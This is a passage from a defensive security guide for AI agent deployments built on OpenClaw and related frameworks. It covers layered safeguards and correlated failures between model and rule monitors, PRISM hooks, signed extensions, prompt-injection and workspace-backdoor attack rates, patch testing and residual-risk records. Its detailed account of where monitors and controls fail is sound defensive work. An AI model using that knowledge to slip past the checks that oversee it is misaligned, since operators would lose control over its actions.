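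A more precise approach is to split the work, as in Podala Narasimha's log example, between an agent that reads untrusted material with read-only tools and another that plans actions without seeing that material. The model for this is CaMeL, a research design in which an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from, so an outsider's text can supply a value, such as the name of a failing service, but cannot choose the next step. An operator can build a rough version with two agents, but its safety depends on what passes between them. Passing a service name from a fixed list carries little risk, but a free-text summary can include the attacker's instructions.

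None of this would have stopped `yahoofinance`, because there was no tool call to refuse. A label such as "This step comes from a skill by an unknown publisher" might still have helped if the framework had shown it to the user before they pasted a command into a terminal. Only the maintainers can add that label reliably, because the agent writes its replies from the whole context and may not mention where a step came from.

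### The enclawed study

Some developers have tried to build stronger package checks into the framework itself. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) compares OpenClaw with enclawed, Metere's fork of it. In enclawed, each extension needs a signed manifest, a file that declares what the extension may do. Enclawed checks the signature and the declared powers before it loads the extension. The open-source edition includes all 125 of OpenClaw's bundled extensions, which suggests that a framework can add these checks without giving up features.

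The study goes much further, claiming that OpenClaw is "architecturally obsolete" because it lacks seven security structures, including the admission check and a set of trusted signing keys. Part of its evidence is that a search of 14,419 OpenClaw source files for function names such as `admitExtension` and `lockTrustRoot` found nothing. But Metere chose those names for enclawed, so OpenClaw's developers had no reason to use them. The search would probably have found nothing even if OpenClaw had equivalent functions.

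Metere also read OpenClaw's documentation for equivalents under other names and reported none, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the search alone. But Metere, who also develops a proprietary edition of the fork, was the only person judging what counted as equivalent. For example, OpenClaw's documentation had included a warning about changed plugin hashes since 19 February, more than two months before the study's date of 2 May. A hash warning is considerably weaker than signed admission, but the study's table uses only "present" and "absent", so it doesn't show partial protection.

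The study's main experiment does not measure how well signed admission works either, because none of its samples was a malicious extension. Metere ran 1,600 harmless and adversarial chat messages through the frameworks, looking for cases where an agent's actions did not match its audit log. enclawed detected every such case, and OpenClaw detected none because it has no component that compares the two.

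Whether signed admission would have blocked a skill like `yahoofinance` depends on whether the check covers skills as well as plugins, and on whose keys the operator accepts. If the operator accepts any registered publisher's key, an attacker with a registered key can pass the check. If the operator accepts only keys from people who have reviewed the package, the check enforces an approved list. Operators can keep such a list on ordinary OpenClaw with a private repository and recorded hashes, without maintaining a fork.

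## How much several layers stop together

No single control stops every attack, so most deployments combine several, such as a sandbox, a permission gate and a list of approved skills. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second layer misses 20% of the attacks that passed the first, so 4% get past both. If the same attacks defeat both layers, 20% still get through, the same as with one layer.

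Most pairs fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 20%, the chance that both miss is 4% + 16% × ρ. A correlation of 0.4 gives 10.4%, more than double the 4% for independent layers.

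Three independent layers of this quality would miss 0.8% of attacks, and six would miss almost none. Real stacks rarely do so well, because some failures defeat every layer at once. *SAGE* (2026) calculates that if a common cause can defeat all the layers in 5% of cases, three layers that otherwise fail independently could still miss up to 5.8% of attacks, and six could miss 5.0%. Removing the common cause would then help more than adding a seventh layer.

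A miss rate measured across a mix of attacks also understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. Someone who can try 25 different attacks, each with a 4% chance of getting past both layers, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What makes layers fail together

| What the layers share | How one failure defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A process | An attacker who takes over the gateway controls its tool policy and any plugin that checks tool calls | Put one check in a proxy under another account, or at the receiving service |
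| Parsing code | A command that the code misreads gets past every check that uses it | Limit what the command can reach, instead of reading its text twice |
| A model | Text that fools the agent may also fool the model reviewing it | Make one of the checks a fixed rule |
| A credential | A stolen gateway token lets an attacker direct the agent and loosen the settings that limit it | Enforce one limit with a credential the gateway doesn't hold |

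The same test applies to configuration files and people. If one file controls both the sandbox and the tool policy, anyone who can edit it can disable both in one change. If the same engineer approves a skill's installation and later its requests, the two approvals are not very independent.

An operator can find most of these overlaps by drawing a diagram of the deployment. Errors that language models share don't appear on a diagram, so someone has to measure them.

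### Pairing a model with a rule

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether checks on agents' actions fail independently. It used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text. Four others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Expected to pass both if independent | Measured |
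|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and the model together did about as well as multiplying their miss rates predicts, but the two models together let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as predicted.

Both models in that pair came from Anthropic, but using different companies' models made little difference. When Yang added a model from DeepSeek, its failures overlapped with the other models' failures about as much as those overlapped with each other. *SAGE* recommends using different vendors to reduce common causes of failure, which is reasonable in principle, but Yang's measurements suggest that for language models that judge agents' actions, a different kind of check helps much more than a different vendor.

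Giving OpenClaw's automatic reviewer a different model from the agent's therefore probably adds less than a full extra layer of protection. The switch is still worth making, because a model checking its own work can keep confirming the same mistake, as Qi, Li and colleagues warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Yang compared reviewers with each other, not with the agent whose actions they reviewed, so the exact figures don't apply here.

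Improving one layer can also leave the stack no better. Yang added cloud-security rules that cut the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth. Every stack of three models already caught every action the new rules caught, so the combined result didn't change.

Adding a different kind of check to a stack of three models helped much more than adding a fourth model. Between 19 and 32 dangerous actions got past all three models, depending on which three were used. The original rules caught 17 to 28 of these, while a fourth model caught between none and 13. An action that a check refers to a person counts here as one it failed to stop.

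One model missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a person was available to handle its referrals, but 9.8% if nobody was. OpenClaw refuses unanswered approval requests by default, so the lower figure is the better guide unless the operator has chosen a looser fallback, in which case the higher one is.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 1.3%. The original rules missed 46 of 87 cases involving cloud and infrastructure actions, which they did not target. The rules and the models each missed most of a set of risky shell scripts from another research team, and their failures overlapped considerably. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and anyone who can read the rules can look for an action that none of them matches.

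Yang states that the study found no significant overlap between the rules and the models in the main test, which is weaker than proving independence. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), published a month later, still lists as an open question whether agents' protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### PRISM's hooks and services

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes defences that operators can add to OpenClaw without changing its code. They consist of a plugin inside the gateway, which uses ten hooks, and four optional services that run outside the gateway.

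| Stage | Hooks | What PRISM does |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | `message_received`, `before_prompt_build` | Scores text for signs of injection and warns the model if the risk has built up |
| Before a tool runs | `before_tool_call` | Blocks dangerous commands, protected paths and private network addresses |
| After a tool runs | `after_tool_call`, `tool_result_persist` | Scans suspicious results and cleans them before OpenClaw saves them |
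| Outgoing text | `before_message_write`, `message_sending` | Catches remaining suspicious text and blocks messages that contain recognisable secrets |
| Session management | Three hooks, for starting a sub-agent, ending a session and starting the gateway | Blocks new sub-agents in very risky sessions, and clears or restores risk scores |

The services are a scanner for text that tools return, a proxy that checks tool requests, a monitor for changes to important files, and a dashboard for reading logs and editing policies. An operator can start with the plugin and add services later.

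PRISM keeps a risk score for each session, so several mildly suspicious events can add up. As the score rises, PRISM first warns the model, then blocks high-risk tools, and then stops the agent from starting sub-agents. The score falls over time, so an attacker who waits long enough between steps may stay below these thresholds.

The scanner is less independent of the plugin than it looks. When a tool returns text, the plugin applies its text rules and sends the text to the scanner only if those rules flag it as suspicious. The scanner therefore can't catch an injection that the rules miss. The scanner also starts by applying the same rules, from the same code library, and uses a language model only if the rules are inconclusive.

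OpenClaw's automatic command review calls its model more often, because a command doesn't have to look suspicious first. The model may therefore catch things that no rule has flagged.

### Where PRISM's improvement came from

Li tested PRISM on 80 hand-written cases, 44 of them attacks and 36 harmless. Of these, 47 were step-by-step scenarios that passed through the hooks. Another 18 were abusive tool requests, such as calls from unauthorised users or commands that start a hidden shell. The other 15 were legitimate tool requests. Li reports the results as rates, which convert to these counts:

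| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases stopped | 95th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 of 44 | 0 of 36 | Under 0.01 ms |
| Text rules only | 18 (0.409) | 8 (0.222) | 0.05 ms |
| Plugin | 20 (0.455) | 7 (0.194) | 0.6 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 24 (0.545) | 5 (0.139) | 12.5 seconds |
| All parts | 42 (0.955) | 5 (0.139) | 15.8 seconds |

The last step adds 18 blocked attacks, and the detailed results confirm that these were the 18 abusive tool requests. PRISM handled 40 of the 47 scenarios correctly with the plugin and scanner, and the same number with all its parts. The whole improvement came from the proxy, which judged all 33 tool requests correctly. PRISM improved because the proxy covered a kind of attack that the other parts had not covered in the test, not because it checked the same text again.

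The test may exaggerate the proxy's contribution, because it applied the proxy's checks to the tool requests but ran the plugin's hooks only on the scenarios. The plugin has its own check for commands that start another shell, so in a live installation it might have blocked a few of the 18 without the proxy.

The false-alarm rate would also be worse in a deployment with few simple tool requests. PRISM stopped none of the 15 legitimate tool requests but five of the 21 harmless scenarios, almost a quarter.

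Li calls the results preliminary, and they come from a small test written by the tool's author. Even if the 44 attacks were a random sample, blocking 42 would be consistent with a true block rate from about 85% to 99%. The test also ran PRISM's parts in a benchmark program, not in a complete OpenClaw gateway under attack.

Because PRISM's path checks don't follow symbolic links, a link with a harmless name could point to a protected file without triggering them. Claw Chain also exploited symbolic links, so an operator shouldn't rely on PRISM to make up for similar flaws in OpenClaw. A separate account for the agent doesn't have this weakness. Li also recommends adding a container or virtual machine and network controls.

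### When more agents mean more risk

Miss rates multiply together only if an attack has to get past every layer. If an attacker needs to fool just one of several agents, each extra agent gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues studied a setup in which several agents propose actions and a controller decides which to carry out. With one agent, attacks succeeded in 24% of trials. With seven agents, any of which could trigger an action, they succeeded in 86%. This is almost exactly the rate expected if the agents fail independently, since the chance that at least one of seven fails is then 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 85%.

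The researchers also tried requiring at least half the agents to propose the same action. The columns below for independent agents are calculated from the 24% rate.

| Agents | Any agent can act: reported | Any agent: if independent | Majority needed: reported | Majority: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
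| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The two sets of reported figures are inconsistent. If each of seven agents falls for an attack 24% of the time, an average trial has 1.68 compromised agents. The group results imply an average of at least 2.3, because four or more agents must fail in 48% of trials and at least one in another 38%. The agents may have been easier to fool in a group, or the single-agent figure may come from a different mix of models and attacks. Elsewhere the paper gives attack success rates of 31% to 37% for the three models it tested. Requiring agreement is clearly safer than letting any agent act, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

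Agents often share a model and read the same material, so they are likely to fail together more often than independent agents would. If any one of seven such agents can act alone, the risk would be below 86%. But a vote among them would protect less than a vote among independent agents, because a sentence that fools one would probably fool most.

Limiting how many agents can take sensitive actions is more reliable. If only two of the seven can run commands, and each independently fails 24% of the time, the risk of a harmful command falls to about 42%. This assumes the other five can't pass instructions to those two.

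### What each layer costs

Jamshidi and colleagues also tested a combination of defences that included policy gates and execution filters. It reduced the attack success rate by 10 percentage points. The agents completed 89% of legitimate tasks, down from 93%, and the median delay rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

The extra 48 milliseconds hardly matter for an agent that takes several seconds to reply. The lost tasks matter more, because legitimate tasks usually far outnumber attacks. If an agent receives 10,000 requests and 10 of them are attacks, then at these rates the defences would prevent about one successful attack and cause about 400 more legitimate tasks to fail. That could be worthwhile if a successful attack would expose a customer database, but might not be if it would only put a wrong entry in a private to-do list.

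The benefit also varied by type of attack. Measured by the paper's risk score, the defences worked best against prompts that tried to give the agent a new role, and did nothing against hidden instructions. Hidden instructions are the main threat to an agent that reads error logs or web pages, so its operator might take on the full burden of running the defences and get very little protection.

False alarms increase with each added layer, because any layer can block a harmless request. Three layers that each block 5% of harmless requests will together block about 14% if their errors are independent. If they tend to block the same harmless requests, the total is closer to 5%. Layers that overlap therefore cause fewer false alarms, but they also stop fewer attacks together.

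Measuring each layer separately can underestimate how many harmless requests the layers will refuse together. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied stacks of safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its rules. They estimated from the individual layers that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, but the complete stack refused 83%. Their safeguards were for chatbots, so an agent's figures would differ, but its operator could easily make the same underestimate.

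PRISM's biggest drawback is delay. With all parts running, including the scanner's language model, the median case took under 2 milliseconds, but 5% took longer than 15.8 seconds. The model ran on the local machine, and only a minority of cases needed it. The plugin and scanner judged 53 of the 80 cases correctly without the model and 55 with it. In this test, the model accounted for two more correct judgments and the proxy for 18. An operator who finds the delay unacceptable could keep the proxy and do without the model.

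### Flaws that combine across components

Some attacks succeed because several components each depend on an assumption that is reasonable by itself. Suwansathit and colleagues identify three such assumptions in the OpenClaw gateway chain, which led from one tool call to commands on the host. The gateway code relied on its callers to supply a safe address. The tool code relied on an unenforced convention to keep addresses safe. The code that forwards commands to connected devices treated permission to run commands as permission to change the rules for running them.

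The maintainers closed the published chain with separate patches, so Suwansathit and colleagues' claim that attacks of this kind resist fixes to individual components is too strong for that case. It is more convincing for future chains, because a patch can correct what one component checks without anyone reviewing whether the remaining assumptions are still compatible. The ten attack surfaces in their analysis form 45 pairs, and a new feature can create a bad combination in any of them.

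They propose that the maintainers add a single policy point that sees the whole request. It would work roughly like this:

1. When a request starts, OpenClaw attaches a record of whether a person, an agent or another session began it.
2. Each component passes the record on with the command and its parameters, in a format that other components can verify.
3. Before a connected device runs the command, the policy point decides whether that originator may request that command with those parameters, whichever components it has passed through.

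If the policy point had also covered the gateway's outgoing connections, it could have stopped the chain at the start. Its input would have shown that an agent, not the operator, was asking the gateway to send its token to an unfamiliar address. At present, a check in the middle of the chain may have only a valid token or an approved program to inspect.

The policy point would be less useful against someone who had already stolen the token, because their requests would appear to come from the operator. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore also recommend that changes to the approval rules go through a separate route that requires more trust, so that a stolen everyday token would not be enough to loosen the rules.

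A single policy point would itself be a common cause of failure, because every route that depended on it would be exposed if it misinterpreted a command. It would replace scattered checks inside OpenClaw, but operators would still need a sandbox and a firewall outside it. The paper proposes the design but does not build or test it, so it is unknown how the design would affect speed or how much work it would take to convert OpenClaw's components.

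Operators can add code at the `before_tool_call` hook to apply one policy to all the agent's tool calls, but that code doesn't check requests from a program that connects directly to the gateway with a stolen token. Applying the policy to every route requires an upstream change.

### Choosing the next layer

The most useful layer to add is usually one that covers an attack route no existing layer covers. A layer's own success rate is a poor guide to how much it will add. A better measure is the number of attacks it stops that the existing layers miss. For the approval gate that Shan and colleagues tested, that number was between one and eight of 47, depending on the model.

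Operators who follow published recommendations can end up adding defences against attack routes they have already covered. Chu sorted defences by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales, and found that they cluster where researchers have studied attacks most. Seven of the 28 combinations had no defences.

An operator can choose a layer in five steps:

1. List the routes by which an attacker could cause serious harm, from the point of entry to the final action.
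2. For each route, write down the existing controls that would stop it. Count controls that share a process, parser, model or credential as one.
3. Mark the routes that have no control, and then those with only one.
4. For each possible new layer, note which of these routes it would cover and whether it could fail for the same reason as an existing control.
5. Compare the harm it would prevent with its delay, false alarms and upkeep.

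The agent that reads error logs and reports on Slack has a gateway that accepts only local connections, a policy plugin that limits its tools, and a firewall that lets it contact only Slack and the model provider. The plugin stops an injected instruction from making the agent send log data to the wrong person. But if an attacker takes over the gateway's process, the plugin no longer helps, and the attacker can still reach Slack through the firewall. The agent also loads skills that nobody has reviewed, and one of them could trick an engineer into installing malware.

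| Possible layer | Routes it newly covers | Routes it covers again | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews tool calls | None | Injected messages | Delay and false alarms |
| More text rules in the plugin | None | Injected messages | Upkeep |
| A Slack account that can post only to the operations channel | Messages to other people after a gateway takeover | Injected messages, enforced by Slack | A short setup |
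| A private repository of reviewed skills | Malicious skills | None | Time to read each skill |

The restricted Slack account is the obvious first choice. It takes little effort, covers a new route, and adds a second, separately enforced control to a route already covered. The skill repository comes next, but if the agent doesn't need third-party skills, removing them is easier. None of the four reliably prevents an injected sentence from putting a false statement in the report, so the engineers should check the log itself before acting on anything important.

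Once every serious attack route has at least one control, a second control on the most harmful route becomes worth adding if it works differently from the first. Yang's results support pairing a fixed rule with a model before adding a second model.

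## Testing the deployment and deciding what risk to accept

A control that worked when it was installed can stop working after an upgrade, often without warning. Operators therefore need repeatable tests and a written record of the risks that remain even when every test passes.

### Choosing which advisories to test

Nobody can write a test for every advisory. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 OpenClaw advisories up to 15 May, 132 more than Suwansathit and colleagues counted a month earlier. For 130 of the 602, the researchers could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, so anyone testing for those flaws may have only the advisory's description to work from.

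Operators can skip advisories for components they don't run. Among the remaining flaws, those closed by a setting or a workaround are the first to test, because someone can reverse a setting without realising what it was for. Flaws that a stranger can reach come next, followed by flaws in components that have needed several fixes. A set of about a dozen tests, run at every upgrade, is more useful than a much larger one that nobody maintains.

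### Writing a harmless check

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) describes a way to test whether a flaw is open without a real attack. A probe tries something harmless that should work only if the flaw is open, such as creating a marker file outside the agent's folder. A positive control then does something permitted through the same component. If the permitted action fails, the result is inconclusive, because a component that rejects everything would also reject the probe and so look fixed.

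For example, an operator can test for the Nextcloud Talk flaw, in which a display name could pass as proof of identity. On a test server, the operator gives an ordinary account a display name that copies an authorised user's ID. That account asks the agent to reply with a random word, and the authorised user then asks for a different one. If only the authorised user gets a reply, the attack is blocked. If both do, it works. If neither does, the agent may be offline. Each test should use new words so that nobody mistakes an old reply for a new one. Garware's tests use a fresh code in each marker file for the same reason.

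The check should test the rule that the flaw broke, not just the published attack. PraisonAI, another agent framework, could load and run a local file of tools without the operator's permission. Its maintainers put this behind a setting, and the original attack no longer worked in version 4.6.31. But a second loader, used for templates, still ran the file with the setting off, so an operator who had only replayed the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was fixed. Version 4.6.32 closed this second gap, which has its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334.

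Garware found the second route by reading source code. An operator who can't do that can still try to produce the forbidden result through each feature that might allow it.

Checks like these also catch wrong version numbers. The official record for a file-writing flaw in the framework CrewAI names no fixed version, and other databases implied that any release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. Garware found that 1.11.0 still wrote outside the permitted folder and 1.11.1 did not.

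One person ran these tests, and only one case showed the original attack failing while a second route stayed open. The PraisonAI probe also called the loaders directly instead of attacking over a network. The study therefore shows that an incomplete fix can pass the obvious test, but not how often this happens.

### Testing before and after an upgrade

The tests belong on a copy of the deployment with invented data and its own credentials:

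1. Run every check on the current version and save the results.
2. Upgrade the copy, keeping the same configuration.
3. Run the checks again and compare.
4. Run a set of ordinary tasks.
5. Upgrade the real deployment and repeat the checks that are safe to run there.

If a route was open before the upgrade and is closed after it, the fix probably works on that route. If a closed route has opened, the upgrade should wait. If a route was closed both times, a workaround may be hiding a failed fix. Deployers can find out by turning the workaround off on the test copy and running the check again. They can also run a new check once against a version known to be vulnerable, to confirm that it detects the flaw.

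The ordinary tasks matter because a fix can break them. *DeepDiff* (2026), a paper on validating security patches, proposes that a patch should change what a program does with the input that triggers the flaw and preserve what it does with inputs it already handled correctly. An agent words its replies differently each time, so operators should compare outcomes instead of text. For the agent that reads error logs, the summary should reach the right Slack channel, a restart request should reach the engineer on duty, and the nightly run should finish. If one of these fails and nobody notices right away, somebody will probably loosen a rule to get it working.

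According to NIST, the US standards institute, fast patching gives attackers less time but makes disruption more likely, while thorough testing does the reverse. Automated checks ease this trade-off because, if the whole set takes half an hour, an operator can test first and still upgrade the same day. According to CADE's *NIST updates cybersecurity guidelines to improve software patching and updates*, NIST has added a control to its security catalogue that requires a review of the cause when an upgrade fails.

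### Breaking each control on purpose

A control also has to block the action if the control itself fails. CrewAI's tool for running code normally used a Docker container, but if Docker was unavailable it fell back to a weaker sandbox without telling anyone. In a response published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, CrewAI said that the fallback was documented and that it was considering an option to refuse to run the code instead. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 9.8, or critical, to a related flaw, the failure to check that Docker is still running. An operator who tested the sandbox only while Docker was working would have missed both problems.

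Each control therefore needs a test in which someone breaks it:

| Control | How to make it fail | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stop the container software | The command doesn't run |
| Policy plugin | Make a test version crash on one marked call | The framework blocks the call |
| Outbound proxy | Stop the proxy | Nothing leaves the machine |
| Human approval | Leave a request unanswered | The request expires and nothing runs |
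| Sender check | Omit the sender's ID | The gate refuses the call |
| Check of approved skills | Remove the list of hashes | The gateway doesn't start |

The test command can print the name of the machine it runs on, which shows whether it ran in the container, on the host or not at all.

If the agent is set to refuse actions when a control fails, it stops working whenever the control does. Someone tired of outages may change the setting back, so the operator should repeat these tests after an outage as well as after an upgrade.

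### How controls decay

A framework update can weaken controls even if nobody attacks them. If a new version renames a hook, the framework may stop calling the operator's old code, even though the plugin is still listed as installed. Changed defaults are just as easy to miss, as are changes such as OpenClaw's new handling of unanswered approval requests. Writing every important setting into the configuration, even when it matches the current default, gives some protection.

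Over time, a list of forbidden settings misses new ones, as OpenClaw's configuration guard did, and a list of permitted addresses keeps services that the agent no longer uses. Removing one address at a time on the test copy shows which ones the agent still needs.

Temporary exceptions are probably the most common problem, since they begin with a good reason. An engineer opens the firewall for an afternoon to install a package, the installation works, and nobody has a reason to think about the firewall again. Each exception should have an owner and an automatic expiry date. If the software can't enforce the date, a scheduled job can restore the stricter setting every night.

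The model can also change, sometimes because the provider updates it while the framework stays the same. Any control that relies partly on the model refusing bad requests then needs retesting.

### A test with 205 attack cases

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, which ran the same 205 attack cases, in 13 categories, against OpenClaw and five products based on it. AutoClaw and QClaw run on the user's computer, while companies host the other three in the cloud. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. OpenClaw's column gives its results with the model GPT-5.4 mini.

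| Category | Cases | OpenClaw | MaxClaw | ArkClaw | KimiClaw | AutoClaw | QClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 14 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Preparing attack resources | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Initial access | 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Keeping access | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
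| Evading defences | 28 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 16 | 14 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Moving to other machines | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Collecting data | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Causing damage | 15 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All cases | 205 | 40 (19.5%) | 33 (16.1%) | 61 (29.8%) | 84 (41.0%) | 102 (49.8%) | 113 (55.1%) |

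The results for each category are a better guide to harm than the totals, which count every success equally, whether the attacker stole a key or did something minor. Many of the successes in reconnaissance and exploration were ordinary administrative commands, such as listing network connections, and one success against AutoClaw only printed four test words. QClaw's result is worrying mainly because attackers could usually both steal credentials and send data out.

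The products used different models, so the table doesn't compare the frameworks alone. Two comparisons partly separate the effects of framework and model. Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw raised successful attacks from 40 to 50, and successful credential thefts from none to four. With Kimi-K2.5 in both, KimiClaw allowed 84 attacks and OpenClaw 50. Changing the framework made more difference here than changing the model, but Shan and colleagues found far larger differences between models when they tested six. An operator therefore has to test the framework together with the model that will be used with it.

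Anyone copying this design should keep the result of every case, because summaries can be wrong. Wang and colleagues say QClaw is well protected when it runs tools, citing 17 successes in 84 cases. But their category counts for those cases add up to 47, and 17 is MaxClaw's figure. The study reports about 1,200 rounds of interaction for six products, or roughly one per case, so a small gap such as 40 versus 33 could be due to chance. An operator should run each important case several times and add harmless tasks, which this test lacked.

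### Attackers who change their approach

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows how a deployment handles those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of how the deployment would handle someone who watches an attack fail and tries another. Chu notes that most published tests use fixed attacks, and that defences typically do worse when attackers can query the protected system and refine their attacks. None of the ten benchmarks in Chu's survey covers attacks that carry over from one session to another.

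Even when attackers don't adapt, a test category with few cases is weak evidence of security. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini blocked all 15 attempts to send data out. If those cases were a random sample, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 18%. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the weakest case.

An attack's success also depends on its form. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study of attacks that build a lasting backdoor in the agent's workspace over several steps. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted injection in a single message.

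A fixed set of test cases is less misleading if operators keep some of them secret from the people who write the rules, who may otherwise write rules that block only the cases they have seen. Operators can also give a tester a day to attack the copy freely, then add any successful attacks to the set. *VeriGrey* (2026) automates part of this search by probing a running agent and recording the steps that expose a weakness. For any attack that still gets through, the operator has to fix the route or write down why it stays open.

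### Recording residual exposure

Chu's survey offers a starting point for that record, because it pairs sets of defences with the risk each leaves. These are four of its seven pairings, in simplified form:

| Attack | Defences to use together | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in web pages, files or email | Separate instructions from data, filter tool output, sandbox tools, confirm irreversible actions | Attack text that looks natural; instructions saved in memory |
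| False entries in long-term memory | Control who can write, compare sources, record origins | Several sources that agree on a false entry; slow drift |
| Compromised tool server | Check hashes and signatures, isolate each server, log calls | A compromised supplier with a valid signature; descriptions that change later |
| One agent corrupting others | Sign messages, mix models, monitor behaviour, isolate channels | Covert cooperation; corruption through shared memory |

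The last column is Chu's judgement, not a measurement, and it can't include anything specific to one deployment. An operator has to restate "instructions saved in memory" as what their own agent remembers and what it could do as a result.

The entry below is for a real flaw without an upstream fix. Garware reported in November 2026 that a third PraisonAI loader, in `agents_generator.py`, was still unpatched. The deployment, people and dates in the entry are invented. In it, a team uses PraisonAI to summarise documents that clients upload, with local tools switched off.

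| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Unpatched tool loader in `agents_generator.py`; no fixed version known |
| Route | An attacker gets a tool file into the folder where PraisonAI looks for tools, and the loader may run it although local tools are off |
| Controls in place | Uploads go to a separate folder under new names. The agent's account cannot write to PraisonAI's own folder. Each job runs in a new container that can contact only the model provider, through a proxy that holds the key. |
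| What an attacker can still do | With a tool file planted another way, such as through the team's release process: run code in the container, read that job's documents, falsify the summary, and use the model up to the spending limit |
| Evidence | Garware reports the flaw but did not test it. On 3 December, a harmless tool file uploaded as a document did not run, an ordinary document produced a correct summary, and an attempt by the agent's account to write to PraisonAI's folder failed. Nobody here has tested the loader itself. |
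| Decision | Accept until the review date |
| Owner | Head of client services; the platform engineer repeats the checks |
| Review date | 4 January 2027 |
| Reopen sooner if | The maintainers release a fix, someone publishes an attack, a check fails, the public can upload files, or the agent gains a new tool or credential |

People leave the fourth row vague more often than any other. The head of client services would learn nothing from "low risk", but the department can judge a specific loss such as "read that job's documents". The evidence row should state what nobody has tested, so that a later reader doesn't take the existence of controls as proof that they work.

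### Accept, reduce, transfer or avoid

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, whose current version dates from April 2022, treats patching as part of managing risk. In its discussion of the guide, the technology news site Cloud Wars lists the usual choices as accepting a risk, mitigating (reducing) it, transferring it or avoiding it.

Accepting a risk means running the agent with the recorded exposure left unfixed. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is tolerable and someone with authority over that loss has agreed to it. NIST recommends that business owners and security teams set the patching strategy together. They should decide which agent risks to accept in the same way, because an engineer can describe what might leak but shouldn't decide alone to put clients' documents at risk.

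Deployers can reduce a risk by adding a control or installing a fix. They usually choose this when a control would block an attack route with little effort.

Transferring a risk means another party takes on some of the work or the loss, for example through a hosted service or insurance. A host may install fixes faster than a small team, but hosting doesn't make the agent itself safer. The three cloud products that Wang and colleagues tested allowed 33, 61 and 84 of the 205 attacks. Insurance can pay for an investigation but can't make a leaked document private again.

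Avoiding the risk means removing whatever creates it. Switching off a feature is a sound choice when few people use it, or when the only other defence is a filter that attackers keep getting past. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reports that the four flaws it covers depend on the Code Interpreter tool. A team whose agents only draft text can disable that tool without losing anything it needs.

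Changing frameworks takes a lot of work and brings in flaws the team doesn't know about yet. It makes sense when the maintainers have declined to change a design decision that affects the agent's main job. It can also make sense when fixes repeatedly turn out to be incomplete. The replacement should pass the same tests before the team switches.

Withdrawing the agent is right when an attacker could use it to cause serious, irreversible harm that no control outside the agent would stop, when nobody will take responsibility for the risk, or when the necessary controls would leave the agent with nothing useful to do. For example, an agent that can make payments based on emails from strangers, with no independent limit on the amount or recipient, should not be running. Withdrawal can be partial, so the agent could still draft the payments while a person with a separate login sends them.

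### How developers make the trade-off

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, about the risks of their agents. The developers often reduced risk by making the product less of an agent. Fifteen limited its ability to adapt, for instance by replacing free planning with a fixed workflow or a set format for answers. Eight restricted its tools, seven required people to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

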